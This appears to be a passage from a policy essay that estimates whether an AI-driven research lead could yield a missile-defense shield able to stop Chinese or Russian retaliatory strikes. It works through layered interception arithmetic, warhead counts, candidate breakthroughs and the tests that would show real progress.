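Pimpale says that the American lead over China, which he puts at seven months, could easily reverse. With the length of task that AI can manage doubling every four months, a lead of that size would let the leader's AI handle tasks about 3.4 times as long:

2^(7 ÷ 4) = about 3.4

A seven-month lead in AI would have a smaller effect on hardware, producing a lead of about seven months on projects that take around four years. In the six-year program above, the leader's AI speeds up the work done on computers tenfold. If the rival's AI sped it up only threefold, that work would take the rival 10 months instead of three, and its whole program would take 52 months against the leader's 45. This estimate crudely assumes that design speed rises in proportion to the length of task AI can complete, but the order of magnitude is probably right.

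Pimpale expects the lead to grow, partly because secrecy would stop researchers who change jobs from taking what they know to rival companies. But the lead would have to grow from months to years before it could help much with motors, factories and flight tests.

If physical production becomes the bottleneck, the country with more factories gains an advantage. Pimpale therefore expects a longer race to favor China, since chips and power stations also depend on industrial capacity. An American lead in design might then matter less than a Chinese lead in manufacturing.

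Russia looks more vulnerable, though perhaps less so than Pimpale assumes, since the best downloadable models for cybersecurity are months rather than years behind the best closed ones. But Russia may not have enough advanced chips to run such models on a large scale, and companies could stop releasing them. The comparison also leaves out any stronger models that AI companies keep for their own use, so the real gap could be wider.

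## What a breakthrough would have to achieve

A lead in AI helps missile defense only if it produces a shield that stops enough of an attack. Simple arithmetic gives the standard each part of the shield would have to meet.

### How good each layer has to be

Suppose a warhead has to get past several layers of defense that fail independently. The share of warheads that gets through the whole defense is the product of the shares that get through each layer:

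leakage = L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₘ

Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, combines this with the size of the attack. If W warheads arrive and the defense has the same chance of stopping each one:

chance that none gets through = (1 − leakage)^W

For a 90 percent chance of stopping all of 20 warheads, leakage can be no more than 1 − 0.9^(1/20), or 0.53 percent. With three equal layers, each can let through the cube root of that, about 17 percent, so it has to stop 83 percent. Larger attacks raise the standard:

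| Warheads | Whole defense must stop | Each of two layers | Each of three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 99.5% | 93% | 83% |
| 200 | 99.95% | 98% | 92% |
| 1,500 | 99.993% | 99% | 96% |

The attack grows 75-fold from the top row of the table to the bottom, but the share of warheads each of three layers must stop rises only from 83 to 96 percent. At the 56 percent success rate of today's scripted tests, a layer would need three shots per warhead to reach 83 percent and four to reach either of the table's higher figures.

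Interceptors may perform worse in real attacks than in scripted tests. In 1999, designers hoped new interceptors would have a success rate of 80 to 85 percent per shot, but Wilkening points out that the Patriot's rate in the 1991 Gulf War was probably only 9 to 25 percent, or less.

A 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead is stricter than the Pentagon's goal at the time, which was 95 percent confidence of destroying 95 percent of an attack. For an attack of 20 warheads, Wilkening takes that goal to mean 95 percent confidence that no more than one gets through. A defense that just met this standard would have only about a 70 percent chance of stopping all 20.

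### Failures that the layers share

The table excludes anything that could make all the layers fail together. If such a failure has a 5 percent chance of happening, its effect depends on whether that chance applies once to the whole defense or separately to each warhead.

Suppose there were a 5 percent chance that the command software would crash and disable every layer for the entire attack. The chance of stopping all the warheads would then fall from 90 percent to 0.95 × 0.9, or 85.5 percent, whatever the size of the attack. The defender could get back to 90 percent by raising each layer's interception rate to 86, 94 or 97 percent for the three attacks, respectively. But no improvement in the layers could raise the chance of stopping all the warheads above 95 percent.

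Wilkening's model applies shared failures to each warhead separately. For example, every layer might take the same well-disguised warhead for a decoy. If this happened to 5 percent of warheads, even layers with no other faults would do badly:

20 warheads: 0.95^20 = about 36 percent

200 warheads: 0.95^200 = about 1 in 28,500

More interceptors would not solve this. Four shots per warhead, each with a 56 percent chance of success, would stop 91.4 percent of warheads, eight would stop 94.9 percent, and a thousand would stop 95 percent. The remaining 5 percent would get through however many interceptors were fired. To have a 90 percent chance of stopping every warhead, the defender would have to reduce these failures to about 0.5 percent of warheads in the smallest attack and 0.05 percent in the middle one.

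A boost-phase layer would help because, as Wilkening (2004) notes in *Airborne Boost-Phase Ballistic Missile Defense*, one shot may destroy a missile's whole payload. If such a layer stopped 90 percent of missiles, the 5 percent of warheads that fooled the later layers would shrink to 0.5 percent of the original attack. That would be just good enough against 20 warheads, but against 200 the chance of stopping them all would still be only 37 percent. If the boost-phase layer shared command software with the others, a crash could still disable every layer.

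### Accepting a few hits

A leader might go ahead without expecting to stop every warhead. Wilkening's model covers this by adding up the chances of no hits, one hit, two hits and so on. For a 200-warhead attack, a leader who wanted to be 90 percent sure of keeping within a limit would need:

| Most hits accepted | Whole defense must stop | Each of three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.95% | 92% |
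| 1 | 99.7% | 86% |
| 3 | 99.1% | 79% |
| 5 | 98.4% | 75% |
| 10 | 96.5% | 67% |

Accepting three hits allows about 17 times as much leakage as accepting none. Two shots in each layer, each with a 56 percent chance of success, would then be enough. But three hits on major cities could kill three million people, based on the American Physical Society's estimate that one warhead could kill a million.

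This tolerance also makes failures that affect one warhead at a time less serious. If each of the 200 warheads had an independent 5 percent chance of getting past every layer, the leader would have about a 58 percent chance of suffering ten hits or fewer. But tolerance doesn't help if the whole defense fails at once. If there were a 5 percent chance of that, even a leader prepared to lose three cities would run the same risk of all 200 warheads getting through.

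### Which forces match which attack

An attack of about 20 warheads is close to what China might be able to launch after an American first strike. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* estimates that in the 2030s at most 22 mobile launchers with fewer than 30 working warheads would survive, even if China's forces were on high alert. It estimates that no more than two or three silo-based missiles would survive. It also argues that Chinese submarines probably could not hit most of the United States from waters where they would be safe.

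The CSIS estimate adapts a model from *Living with Uncertainty* (Wu, 2020), which found that China's ability to retaliate was "far from assured" in 1984, 2000 and 2010. A surprise attack in peacetime might leave China with even less ability to retaliate today, because it probably stores nearly all of its roughly 620 warheads apart from their launchers (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*).

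The estimate would be far too low if China fired its silo missiles before American warheads reached them. *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang, 2026) recounts the Pentagon's claim that China has begun building the ability to do this. Kristensen and colleagues can match the Pentagon's count of Chinese warheads only by assigning up to 160 of them to China's new silos. If all 160 were on missiles that launched in time, an attack of 30 warheads would become one of 190. A few minutes' warning could therefore move China from the smallest case to the middle one.

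Russia could mount a 200-warhead attack with a small part of its force. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists 16 missiles on each newer submarine, with an estimated four warheads apiece, and 180 mobile Yars launchers with three warheads each. If two submarines and a tenth of the Yars launchers survived, Russia would have:

(2 × 16 × 4) + (18 × 3) = 182 warheads

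In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy says a single submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads. Russian submarines now carry far fewer, but the middle case would still require only a few of them.

The 1,500 warheads in this attack are roughly what Russia has deployed on missiles, assuming none have been destroyed first. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) count 892 deployed warheads on land-based missiles and 704 on submarines in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, for a total of 1,596, with about 200 more at bomber bases. Another count, *Current status* (2026), gives about 1,530 for the whole deployed force. The treaty that limited these weapons expired in February 2026, and Russia could increase its deployed warheads by up to 60 percent, though refitting all its ICBMs might take several years.

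A first strike might not reduce Russia's surviving arsenal to the middle case. An older Rethink Priorities paper, *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike*, estimates that between 450 and 1,240 Russian warheads would survive. This is a problem for Pimpale's scenario, because Russia, the rival weakest in AI, would probably have far more warheads left than China. Even a shield that could stop 200 warheads would not be enough unless AI that could find submarines and mobile launchers helped the attacker cut Russia's surviving force severalfold.

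These numbers will also change in response to the shield. Zhang concludes from Chinese sources that how much China expands its arsenal will depend heavily on American missile defenses and on American weapons that threaten China's own. The Carnegie Endowment's James Acton, in *Optimal Deterrence*, expects Russia to field a larger force too. If the attack grew from 20 warheads to 200 while the United States was building its shield, each of three layers would have to halve its leakage.

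### Four possible breakthroughs

AI-driven research could improve several parts of a shield, but no single improvement would meet every requirement.

| Breakthrough | Requirement it meets | What it leaves unmet | Cheapest known answer | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much lighter orbital interceptors | Reaching a missile in time without a huge satellite | Enough interceptors near one launch site | Launch missiles together | Knowledge, then the enemy's choice |
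| Very cheap mass production | Enough shots | Recognizing warheads, and avoiding shared faults | Balloon decoys | Manufacturing |
| High-power lasers in orbit | Hitting many missiles in a salvo | Protecting the satellites | Shield and spin the missile | Knowledge |
| Sensors that reveal mass | Recognizing warheads | Enough shots at the real ones | Tie the balloons to the warhead | Knowledge, then the enemy's choice |

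Lighter interceptors would make a boost-phase layer much easier to launch. Better thrusters and faster decisions could cut the weight of Wright's satellite by about three-quarters, but each interceptor would still cover only a small region. If each shot had a 56 percent chance of success, the layer would need three interceptors within reach of every missile to stop 83 percent of them, so a constellation that could guarantee only one interceptor within reach would have to triple in size. AI might supply the missing engineering knowledge, but the rival would still choose where and when to launch, unless a first strike had left it only a few scattered launchers.

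Mass production would provide the extra interceptors, and enough spares for frequent tests that could reveal faults shared by every interceptor. Pimpale concedes that manufacturing is the obstacle, and balloon decoys would still be a cheap countermeasure.

Lasers would help most against salvos, since a 10-megawatt beam could destroy an unshielded missile in seconds. They would also make the layers of the defense more independent, because a laser shares little hardware with a kill vehicle. Engineers still need to learn how to remove the waste heat and keep the mirrors aligned.

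Older kinds of laser avoid some of these problems but create others. Pimpale notes that chemical lasers reached megawatt power in the late 1970s by venting their heat with the spent gas, but a satellite carrying one would soon run out of fuel. Project Excalibur was a Strategic Defense Initiative design for an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion. Pimpale effectively rules it out because developing it would require nuclear tests, which would alert the rival, and more capable AI would not remove that problem.

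Sensors that reveal mass would be the hardest for an attacker to counter. If a sensor could identify any object lighter than 100 kg, a tenth of the mass of a one-tonne warhead, a convincing decoy would have to weigh at least that much. A missile with 100 kg to spare could then carry one decoy instead of up to 100 balloons. Tying balloons to the warhead would add less weight, but the lines could tangle, and the attacker might have to test the arrangement in space before relying on it.

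Mass sensors and cheap kill vehicles would work especially well together. Suppose the attacker can afford only one heavy decoy per warhead and a midcourse defense has to do the whole job by itself. At 56 percent per shot, it would need:

| Warheads | Shots per object | Kill vehicles | Interceptors carrying 24 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7 | 280 | 12 |
| 200 | 10 | 4,000 | 167 |
| 1,500 | 12 | 36,000 | 1,500 |

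The top row agrees with the estimate in an older study, *How Much Ballistic Missile Defense Is Enough?*, that 100 interceptors would handle 10 to 20 apparent warheads, at five to ten interceptors each.

So the number of shots needed would not necessarily defeat a shield, even against 200 warheads. Wilkening considers four interceptors at once a reasonable upper limit for each target, because the defender has to track and guide them all. Kill vehicles that guided themselves might raise that limit. Shared failures, which the table leaves out, are a more serious problem. If a design flaw or an unexpected disguise gave each of 200 warheads even an independent 1 percent chance of evading every kill vehicle, the chance of stopping them all would fall below 14 percent, however many kill vehicles the defender had.

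### Signs of real progress

One of the earliest signs of a breakthrough could be an experiment in space that distinguished heavy objects from balloons by pushing them. It would not need an interceptor, and it would address the longest-standing problem in midcourse defense, which is telling warheads from decoys.

An intercept against unannounced decoys would be stronger evidence. A separate team would design the decoys, and neither the crew nor the programmers would know what they looked like. At least one test should hide the warhead in a balloon, and some should take place at night. The decoys would have to change from test to test, or a classifier could learn the previous set. The Pentagon could keep the designs secret while letting its independent testing office report whether the crew had been told about them.

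For orbital interceptors, the equivalent is a hit on a solid-fuel missile while its motors are burning. The result would mean much more if the crew did not know the launch time and had not moved the interceptor out of its normal orbit beforehand. Hitting several missiles launched together, or one that burned out in 100 seconds, would be better still. A laser in orbit would have to hold its beam on a rising missile hundreds of kilometers away, destroy it, and move on to another without a long pause to cool.

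A fulfilled contract for thousands of orbital interceptors at under $1 million each would be much stronger evidence of progress on cost than any forecast. Outsiders would also want to see faster development before crediting AI with the saving. A new motor that went from first design to successful flight in a year or two, with few failed firings, would be a good sign.

The behavior of rivals is a less reliable guide, because they may be responding to a shield that they only expect.

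Showing that shared failures are rare would be the hardest part. To establish with 95 percent confidence that they affect fewer than 5 percent of warheads, the defense would have to stop 59 warheads in a row under realistic conditions. Showing that the rate is low enough for a 20-warhead attack would take 569 in a row, and for a 200-warhead attack about 5,700. At ten warheads per test and one test a week, reaching 569 would take about 13 months, though warheads in the same test would not be fully independent evidence. The present system has averaged less than one intercept test a year.
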